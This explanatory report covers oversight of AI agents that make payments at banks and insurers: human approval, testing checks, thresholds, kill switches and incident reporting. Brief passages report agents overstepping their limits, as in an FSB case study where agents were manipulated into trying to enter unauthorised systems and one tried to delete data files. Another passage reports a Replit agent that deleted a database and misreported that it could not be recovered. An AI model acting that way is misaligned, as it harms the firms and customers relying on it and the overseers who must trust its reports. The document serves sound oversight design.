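In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the FSB questioned whether having a person approve AI decisions is a good governance tool, and suggested that it matters more for the firm to retain overall accountability (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). In its draft the following month, the FSB also leaned towards having people set limits on what agents may do rather than approve each decision.

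The final guidance in October seems to point in the other direction. Reuters reports that the FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents and called for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses. The FSB cited the responses to its draft, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks they carry. DIGIT reports that in one of the FSB's case studies, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

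The officials say a firm cannot fulfill its duty simply by having a person approve actions, while the final guidance addresses which actions are risky enough to need that approval. A bank can accept both positions by requiring approval for a few dangerous actions and remaining answerable for all of them, including those its approvers pass without careful review. The Asian Banker notes that even the June draft, which expected machines to do much of the monitoring, left ultimate accountability with institutions and individuals.

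The two positions would conflict if "more intensive" meant more approvals. The experiments suggest that longer queues and rarer errors both make people less alert, so a bank that responded to the FSB by doubling the number of requests could catch fewer mistakes. It would do better to give reviewers more time and better information for each request. On the evidence above, the officials are right to doubt approval as firms commonly practise it, and the FSB is right to want a person involved where an error would be serious and that person has some way of recognising it.

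The FSB also dropped a suggestion from its draft that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". Instead, it says firms should recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, Reuters reports. A manager who reviews a colleague's work knows which mistakes people make and often skips the parts a competent person would never get wrong. An agent may get those parts wrong, for example by matching a difficult invoice correctly and then paying it in the wrong currency.

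### Approving fraud rules instead of payments

A firm can fit approval to the speed at which people work. At one bank in the FSB's draft, an agent proposes fraud rules and analysts approve each one. The bank's systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day from transactions, card and online payments, and customers' use of its digital services.

Nobody could review the signals themselves. At one second each, 80 million signals would take about 22,000 hours, or a full working day for nearly 2,800 people. There are far fewer rules. If the agent drafted ten a day, one analyst could spend 45 minutes on each. Unlike an instant payment, a rule doesn't have to take effect within seconds, so the analyst has time to test it on old data first.

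Other changes may have contributed to the fall in the bank's fraud losses, so the fall does not measure the effect of the approval. The FSB does not report how many rules the analysts rejected or how many legitimate payments the approved rules blocked.

An analyst can still approve a bad rule, which has a much larger effect than one bad payment. Before deciding, she needs to see what the rule would have done to past payments. Suppose the agent proposes blocking first-time transfers above £500 made between midnight and 5 a.m., and a test on last month's payments shows that the rule would have stopped 3,000 transfers, of which 40 were fraudulent. The rule sounds reasonable, so an analyst who saw only its wording might well approve it, but she would probably send it back if she saw that it would have blocked 2,960 legitimate transfers.

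## Testing the checks, setting thresholds and running them

Trying a fraud rule on last month's payments costs little and harms nobody. A firm can test its whole checkpoint the same way before it lets the agent act. A sensible order of work is:

1. Replay past cases.
2. Run the agent and the checks on today's work, without letting the agent act.
3. Plant known errors.
4. Launch with low limits.
5. Widen the limits one at a time.

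The firm should choose its pass marks before it sees any results. The FSB prefers this to deciding afterwards what counts as adequate. Many firms are unsure where to set the mark. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports that respondents asked whether 90% accuracy is enough or 95% is necessary, and whether an AI system has to match staff or clearly beat them. A percentage alone can't settle this, because at 10,000 payments a day, 99.5% accuracy still means 50 wrong payments. It is better to decide how many wrong payments, and of what size, the firm can bear, and set the pass mark accordingly.

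### From old payments to live ones

To replay past cases, the insurer runs last quarter's invoices through the agent and the checkpoint on a separate copy of its systems, then compares the results with what its clerks paid. The copy must hold the supplier records as they stood on each day. With today's records, the checkpoint would block correct old payments to every supplier that has since changed banks. A replay can also miss problems, because the history contains only errors that clerks made and somebody noticed, and an agent may misread invoices in ways that no clerk would.

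A bad result at this stage does little harm. In one of the FSB's case studies, a large bank tested a machine-learning model for its trading business and found that it did not consistently beat the simpler model already in use. The training data also did not represent the data the model would receive in practice. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

In the second step, the agent reads today's invoices and proposes payments, and the checkpoint gives its verdicts. The insurer switches off the executor, and clerks pay as before. This is the best time to measure how often the agent is wrong. If staff thoroughly check 2,000 proposals and find ten errors, the true error rate is probably between 0.24% and 0.92%. At 10,000 payments a day, that is between 24 and 92 wrong payments daily.

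The insurer should also count how often each rule fires, because a rule that never fires remains untested. According to Google's report on its June 2025 outage, quoted by Willison (2025), the company had installed new code for checking usage limits region by region without trouble, but only because nothing during the installation triggered the faulty part. Two weeks later, a policy change containing blank fields triggered it. Google's systems copied the change worldwide within seconds, and the checking software crashed repeatedly. Google said a switch for turning the feature on gradually would have exposed the fault before release, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

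Trading firms have the most experience with launches. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten of them and found that they released new algorithms slowly and in phases. Some began with small pilot trades and examined them closely. The UK text of RTS 6, which the FCA publishes as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires firms to set limits on the value and number of orders, among other things, before an algorithm goes live.

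The insurer might start with 100 payments a day, of up to £100 each, to 20 established garages. Staff can check every payment afterwards, which at five minutes each takes about eight hours of staff time a day. Checking every payment would be impossible at full volume, so it makes sense to collect the evidence while volume is low. If staff find no errors in 3,000 payments over 30 working days, the insurer could be 95% confident that the rate of wrong payments is below about 0.1%.

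That result applies only to small payments to those garages. Many firms in the FCA's review put an algorithm through the full approval process again before using it in a new market, even if it had worked elsewhere for years. The insurer should do the same before its agent starts paying hospitals. Raising one limit at a time also makes it easier to find the cause if errors increase.

### What a clean test proves

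Suppose the insurer plants 300 errors and the checks catch all of them. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of catching all 300 would be (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the insurer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. When a test has no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of planted errors, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 errors.

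| Misses among 300 planted errors | Miss rate in the test | The true rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

The limit holds only for errors like those the insurer planted. If the 300 planted errors consist of 50 each of six types, catching them all shows only that the miss rate for any one type is below about 6%. If none of them is a changed bank account, the test doesn't measure how often the check misses that kind of error.

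The FCA has tested how firms screen names against sanctions lists. According to AML Analytics (2026), which sells such tests, systems identified the right party in 90% of cases when the name matched exactly, but in only 75% when the spelling varied slightly. A firm that tested its system with only exact names would have greatly overestimated how well it worked.

A-Team Insight reports that some failures occurred because systems excluded one-word names or names containing digits, or because long names exceeded a character limit. Such faults can arise before the check starts, so it is best to plant errors at the beginning of the process. The insurer should email in a doctored invoice instead of typing a faulty proposal straight into the checkpoint. FinCrime Dynamics, another vendor, shortens names and dates in its test data to imitate such limits, and tests newly sanctioned names to see whether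 a firm's list has been updated.

Staff who see the planted errors may tune the checks to catch only those errors. A-Team Insight describes the same risk for firms that test their money-laundering controls on the FCA's artificial data, as they could adapt to the patterns in the data without detecting more crime in general. Hiding a third of the planted errors from the people who adjust the checks would guard against this.

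The insurer also has to test the checks on correct payments. If they stop none of 300, the false-block rate could still be 1%, which would mean about 100 payments wrongly stopped each day if the insurer handles 10,000 a day.

### Ten thousand payments in a day

The value of a check depends on which errors the other checks miss. Suppose a large insurer's agent proposes 10,000 payments a day, of which 50 are wrong. The fixed rules stop 30 of the wrong payments and, for simplicity, no correct ones. A second model flags half of the remaining 20 wrong payments and 2% of the 9,950 correct ones. Approvers review every flagged payment, catch 80% of the errors among them and release all the correct ones.

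| | Wrong payments | Correct payments |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes | 50 | 9,950 |
| Pass the fixed rules | 20 | 9,950 |
| The second model sends to people | 10 | 199 |
| Approvers release | 2 | 199 |
| **Run in the end** | **12** | **9,950** |

Three approvers receive 209 payments a day to check, about one in 21 of them wrong. At five minutes each, the checks take more than 17 hours, or nearly six hours per approver, which is a long time to stay alert. The EU lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, though *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over a session.

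If tired approvers catch only 40% of the flagged errors, 16 wrong payments go through instead of 12. Ten would go through even if approvers caught every flagged error, because the second model never flagged those ten.

Improving the fixed rules would help more. If the rules stopped 40 wrong payments instead of 30, the second model would flag five of the ten left, approvers would catch four of those, and six would run. The approvers would also have slightly less to do. The insurer should therefore look for errors that a rule could catch before it considers training or hiring approvers.

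### Moving the threshold

A second model usually gives a score, and the insurer chooses the score at which a payment goes to a human approver. The table adds two invented alternatives to the example. The last two columns show the results with alert approvers and with tired ones.

| Threshold | Wrong payments flagged | Correct payments flagged | Hours of review | Wrong payments that run, 80% caught | Wrong payments that run, 40% caught |
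|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 of 20 | 50 (0.5%) | 4.6 | 16 | 18 |
| Middle | 10 of 20 | 199 (2%) | 17.4 | 12 | 16 |
| Low | 15 of 20 | 796 (8%) | 67.6 | 8 | 14 |

The low threshold looks best, but it needs 12 approvers instead of three. If the insurer lowers the threshold and keeps three approvers, they have about 80 seconds for each payment. If their catch rate then falls below 53%, more wrong payments would go through than at the middle threshold with alert approvers, even though more errors would be flagged.

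At £40 an hour, lowering the threshold from high to middle costs about £510 a day and stops four more wrong payments, or roughly £130 each. Lowering it from middle to low costs about £500 for each further wrong payment stopped. By the break-even rule, the second change is worthwhile only if a typical wrong payment of this kind costs the insurer more than £500.

The insurer can make its own version of this table from the planted errors and the run without live payments. The scores will shift as the work changes, so it needs to repeat the exercise. Separate thresholds for different types of payment, such as a low one for new suppliers, will often work better than adjusting a single threshold for all of them.

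### What to watch each day

The insurer can never see directly how many wrong payments ran, so it has to watch figures that would change if the checks weakened.

| Figure | An ordinary day in the example | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by each fixed rule | 30 in total | At zero, the rule may be broken; a jump may come from a faulty data feed |
| Share of payments the second model flags | 2.1% | The model, the agent or the invoices have changed |
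| Lookups that fail or time out | A handful | Payments are about to queue |
| Oldest payment waiting for an approver | Less than a day old | There are too few approvers |
| Wrong payments that approvers refuse | 8 | Approvers are missing more, or the agent is making fewer errors |
| Planted errors that approvers refuse | 3 of 4 | Approvers' attention has changed |
| Payments released under a bypass | 0 | Staff are working around a rule |

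Daily figures vary by chance. With an average of eight justified refusals a day, there will be three or fewer on about one day in 24 even if nothing has changed. A weekly total of 20 instead of the usual 40 is a clear warning.

Planted errors help explain such a drop. Airports project false threats onto the X-ray images of roughly 1% to 4% of bags. Four planted payments a day would make up about 2% of the approvers' queue and total 80 after 20 working days. If approvers caught 64 of them, their true catch rate would probably be between 70% and 87%, a range narrow enough to tell alert approvers from tired ones.

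Staff should also check some payments after release. In the example, only about one released payment in 830 is wrong, so someone who checks 100 random payments a day will find an error roughly every eight working days. Checking payments that scored just below the second model's threshold is likely to find more errors. It is also worth rechecking some payments that approvers released, as some trading firms in the FCA review did with random samples of closed alerts.

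The FSB also suggests watching which tools and databases an agent uses. If an invoice agent starts reading far more customer files than its task requires, something is wrong even if every payment is correct.

### Backlogs

Three approvers who each spend six hours a day on reviews can handle 216 payments a day, and in the example they receive 209. If one of them is away for a week, the other two can handle only 144 a day, so the backlog grows by 65 a day and reaches 325 by the end of the week. When the third returns, the team can clear only seven payments from the backlog each day, which takes about nine weeks. With a fourth approver, it would take less than five days.

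The FCA's review found similar pressure at some trading firms, where a few people had to handle many alerts about possible market abuse. A manager facing a backlog will be tempted to let old payments through automatically or to tell approvers to hurry. Both remove the check when nobody has time to notice the results. It is safer to slow the agent down or keep trained staff from another team in reserve. If the insurer raises the threshold instead, it should record who made the decision, how many more wrong payments it expects and when it will restore the old threshold.

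### How a bypass becomes a habit

Sometimes a rule is faulty and staff need a way round it. Suppose the supplier file arrives late one Monday, the checkpoint refuses every payment, and a manager switches off the checks for two hours so the garages can be paid. The next time the file is late, someone does the same without asking, and by the end of the quarter staff routinely switch off the checks on Mondays.

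At 1,000 payments an hour, 2,000 payments would go through unchecked in two hours, and about ten of them would be wrong. That is nearly as many wrong payments as get through on an entire normal day, and nobody would see any difference on the screen.

A bypass should cover one rule, need a second person's consent and expire automatically after a set time, such as an hour. When the file arrives, the checkpoint can run the skipped check on everything released in the meantime, and staff can still cancel any next-day payments that fail. The insurer should also count bypasses by reason. A second bypass for the same reason means the process has a fault that someone has to fix, in this case the late delivery of the file.

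### Retesting after a change

Replacing the agent's model calls for a new test. So does a new invoice layout, a rewritten instruction, a different threshold or a change to the approvers' screen, but a firm can more easily overlook these. The change that ruined Knight Capital was moving a counter in its software. In the FCA's review, some trading firms rechecked changes that staff had classed as minor, in case any should have counted as material. Under RTS 6, a person designated by senior management must review every material change before it goes live, in depth proportionate to its size.

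Vendors can also change a model without telling the firm. Respondents to the FCA complained that large models inside other companies' products change continuously, without users being able to see the changes. A contract can require notice, and some vendors let customers stay on a fixed version. The insurer can run the same 300 planted errors through a test copy every night, so that an unannounced update shows up as a different result the next morning.

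When comparing an old model with a new one, the insurer should look at the individual errors as well as the totals. Suppose the new model catches 25 planted errors that the old one missed, but misses ten that the old one caught. The new model is probably better overall, but if eight of those ten are changed bank accounts, the insurer should not switch until another check covers that kind of error.

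Changes to rules and settings need the same gradual release as software. After two worldwide outages in late 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, began releasing most configuration changes in stages instead of to its whole network at once. It watches for faults during the release and automatically reverses a bad change. If a new configuration is unreadable, the system keeps the last one that worked. A payment checkpoint could also keep its last working rules, and refuse payments if it had no valid rules.

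### Testing a kill switch

One of those outages came from a kill switch that Cloudflare's engineers used on 5 December 2025 to turn off an internal testing tool (Cloudflare, 2025). They had used the switch several times before and followed the written procedure, but they had never applied the switch to a rule that starts a further set of rules. The software skipped the rule as intended, then crashed when it looked for the result the rule would have produced. The change reached every server within seconds. For about 25 minutes, requests failed for customers who accounted for 28% of the company's web traffic.

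A firm should therefore test each kind of stop its kill switch can make. For the insurer, this could mean stopping payments to one supplier, one type of payment, one agent or the entire executor. The FSB lists such partial stops, including a gradual return of work from the AI system to people, alongside a complete shutdown. Staff will hesitate less to stop one supplier's payments than to stop everything.

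In a test, the insurer should measure the time from the decision to stop payments until the last one leaves. At 1,000 payments an hour, 50 more go out during a three-minute delay. Staff then have to find out what happened to any payments the executor was sending when it stopped.

The work must also continue while the agent is stopped. If 15 clerks can each prepare 100 payments a day, they can replace only 15% of the agent's output, so the insurer needs to decide in advance which payments are urgent. Restarting is also risky because thousands of waiting payments could reach the checkpoint together, some with expired approvals, so the agent should start again under low limits.

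Two requirements in RTS 6 are worth copying outside trading. Firms must test every year that their controls, including the kill switch, still work at twice the highest volume of the past six months. They must also test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

The people who need the switch must be able to use it when other systems are down. Cloudflare protects its own tools with its own products, so an outage could lock its engineers out of the tools needed to fix it. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and it covered few tools. The company has since built back-up access to 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 staff in April 2026.

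### When a wrong payment gets through

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt imports a new supplier file on Monday night, and a fault moves the account numbers down by one row, so each supplier is listed with the account number of the one above it. The bank's agent pays suppliers in batches, and the bank has opted out of comparing names with account numbers for batch payments. The payments match the file, so the fixed rules pass them. On Wednesday at 10 a.m., a supplier calls to ask where its money is.

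Staff should stop payments before looking for the cause. If they can see at once that Monday's import is to blame, they can halt only the payments to suppliers in that file. Otherwise, they should halt all supplier payments and narrow the halt once they know more. Knight's technicians looked for the cause first, and the losses grew in the meantime.

Next, staff need to find every payment with the same cause. Searching for complaints would find only one, but if the log records which version of the supplier record each payment used, staff can search for Monday's version. That might find 630 payments, including 210 that are still waiting and can be cancelled immediately.

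The other 420 have gone, and the bank has to ask for the money back. The agent should not handle this, because an agent that is wrong about what it has done is poorly placed to repair it. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a case in which Google's coding agent tried to create a folder, didn't notice that this had failed, and lost a user's files by moving them there. When asked to undo this, the agent searched for the files in the folder that had never existed. In another case, an agent from the company Replit deleted a database and told its owner that it couldn't be recovered, but he recovered it. Vanlightly recommends recovery methods outside the agent, such as a log of every operation, older versions of each record and back-ups that the agent can't alter.

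The bank still owes 420 suppliers their money, but the duplicate rule will block payment of any invoice that the records show as paid. Staff should be able to mark a payment as misdirected, with a second person's approval, so that the rule allows exactly one replacement. Switching off the rule would be quick but dangerous, because real duplicates could then be paid along with the corrections.

On the same day, the bank should contact both the suppliers it failed to pay and those that received someone else's money. Prompt contact with the second group matters just as much, because the money is easier to recover before it is spent. Each message should give the amount, what the supplier needs to do and when the correction will arrive. After the repair, the bank can add a shifted supplier file to the errors it plants to test its checks.

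### Reporting deadlines

Financial firms in the EU must report major computer-related incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), whether or not an AI system was involved. A single misdirected payment would rarely count as major, but several hundred with the same cause might, depending on how many clients the incident affects, how long it lasts and what it costs. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the reporting deadlines. The table applies them to the Frankfurt bank, assuming it classifies the incident as major at 3 p.m. on Wednesday and sends its first report at 6 p.m.

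| Report | Deadline | For the Frankfurt bank | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Initial** | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it | Wednesday, 7 p.m. | What happened, how the bank discovered it, why it is major, which countries it affects |
| **Intermediate** | 72 hours after the initial report, even if nothing has changed | Saturday, 6 p.m. | When it began, the effect on clients, temporary measures |
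| **Final** | One month after the latest intermediate report | One month after that report | Root cause, losses, money recovered |

If the bank does not classify the incident until 9 a.m. on Thursday, it has one hour left, because the 24 hours end at 10. If it takes longer than 24 hours to classify the incident as major, it has four hours from the classification. Under the regulation, some smaller firms can wait until noon on the next working day when a deadline falls on a weekend, but banks cannot do so for the first two reports. A firm that cannot meet a deadline must tell the authority before the deadline passes and explain why.

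Other deadlines may apply at the same time. Disclosing payment details to the wrong person may be a personal data breach, which the GDPR generally requires firms to report to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. American banks must notify their regulator of a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred.

Most of the first report's contents come from the log. A bank that can find the 630 payments in ten minutes can easily fill in the report, but one that has to reconstruct them from emails will probably still be counting on Saturday. Having someone draft the report against the clock would be a useful part of the kill switch drill.

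### Near misses

In the example with 10,000 payments, approvers stop eight wrong payments a day that the fixed rules had passed. At 40 a week, these near misses let a firm learn much faster than it could from actual losses, but most firms would simply refuse the payments without studying them.

For each one, the approver can pick a cause from a short list. If 15 of the 40 are credit notes that the agent read as invoices, a programmer can write a rule for credit notes. The rule leaves approvers fewer errors to catch and may also stop some credit notes that the second model never flagged. A sudden rise in one cause can also reveal a fault before any payment goes wrong. For instance, if a garage chain changes its invoice layout, approvers may refuse several of its invoices in one morning.

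Citigroup took a minor loss in November 2020 after a trader closed a warning box, and the much larger loss followed 18 months later. If the bank had investigated why traders were dismissing these boxes, and not only how to correct that day's orders, it might have changed the screen before the second loss.

People will report near misses only if reporting is quick and doesn't get them into trouble. A clerk whose bonus depends on having few errors has an incentive to hide a mistake of her own that she notices just before release. The FSB encourages financial firms to share near misses through secure information-sharing centres. This would be particularly useful for faults in a widely used model, since one bank may catch a wrong payment that another bank using the same model would miss.
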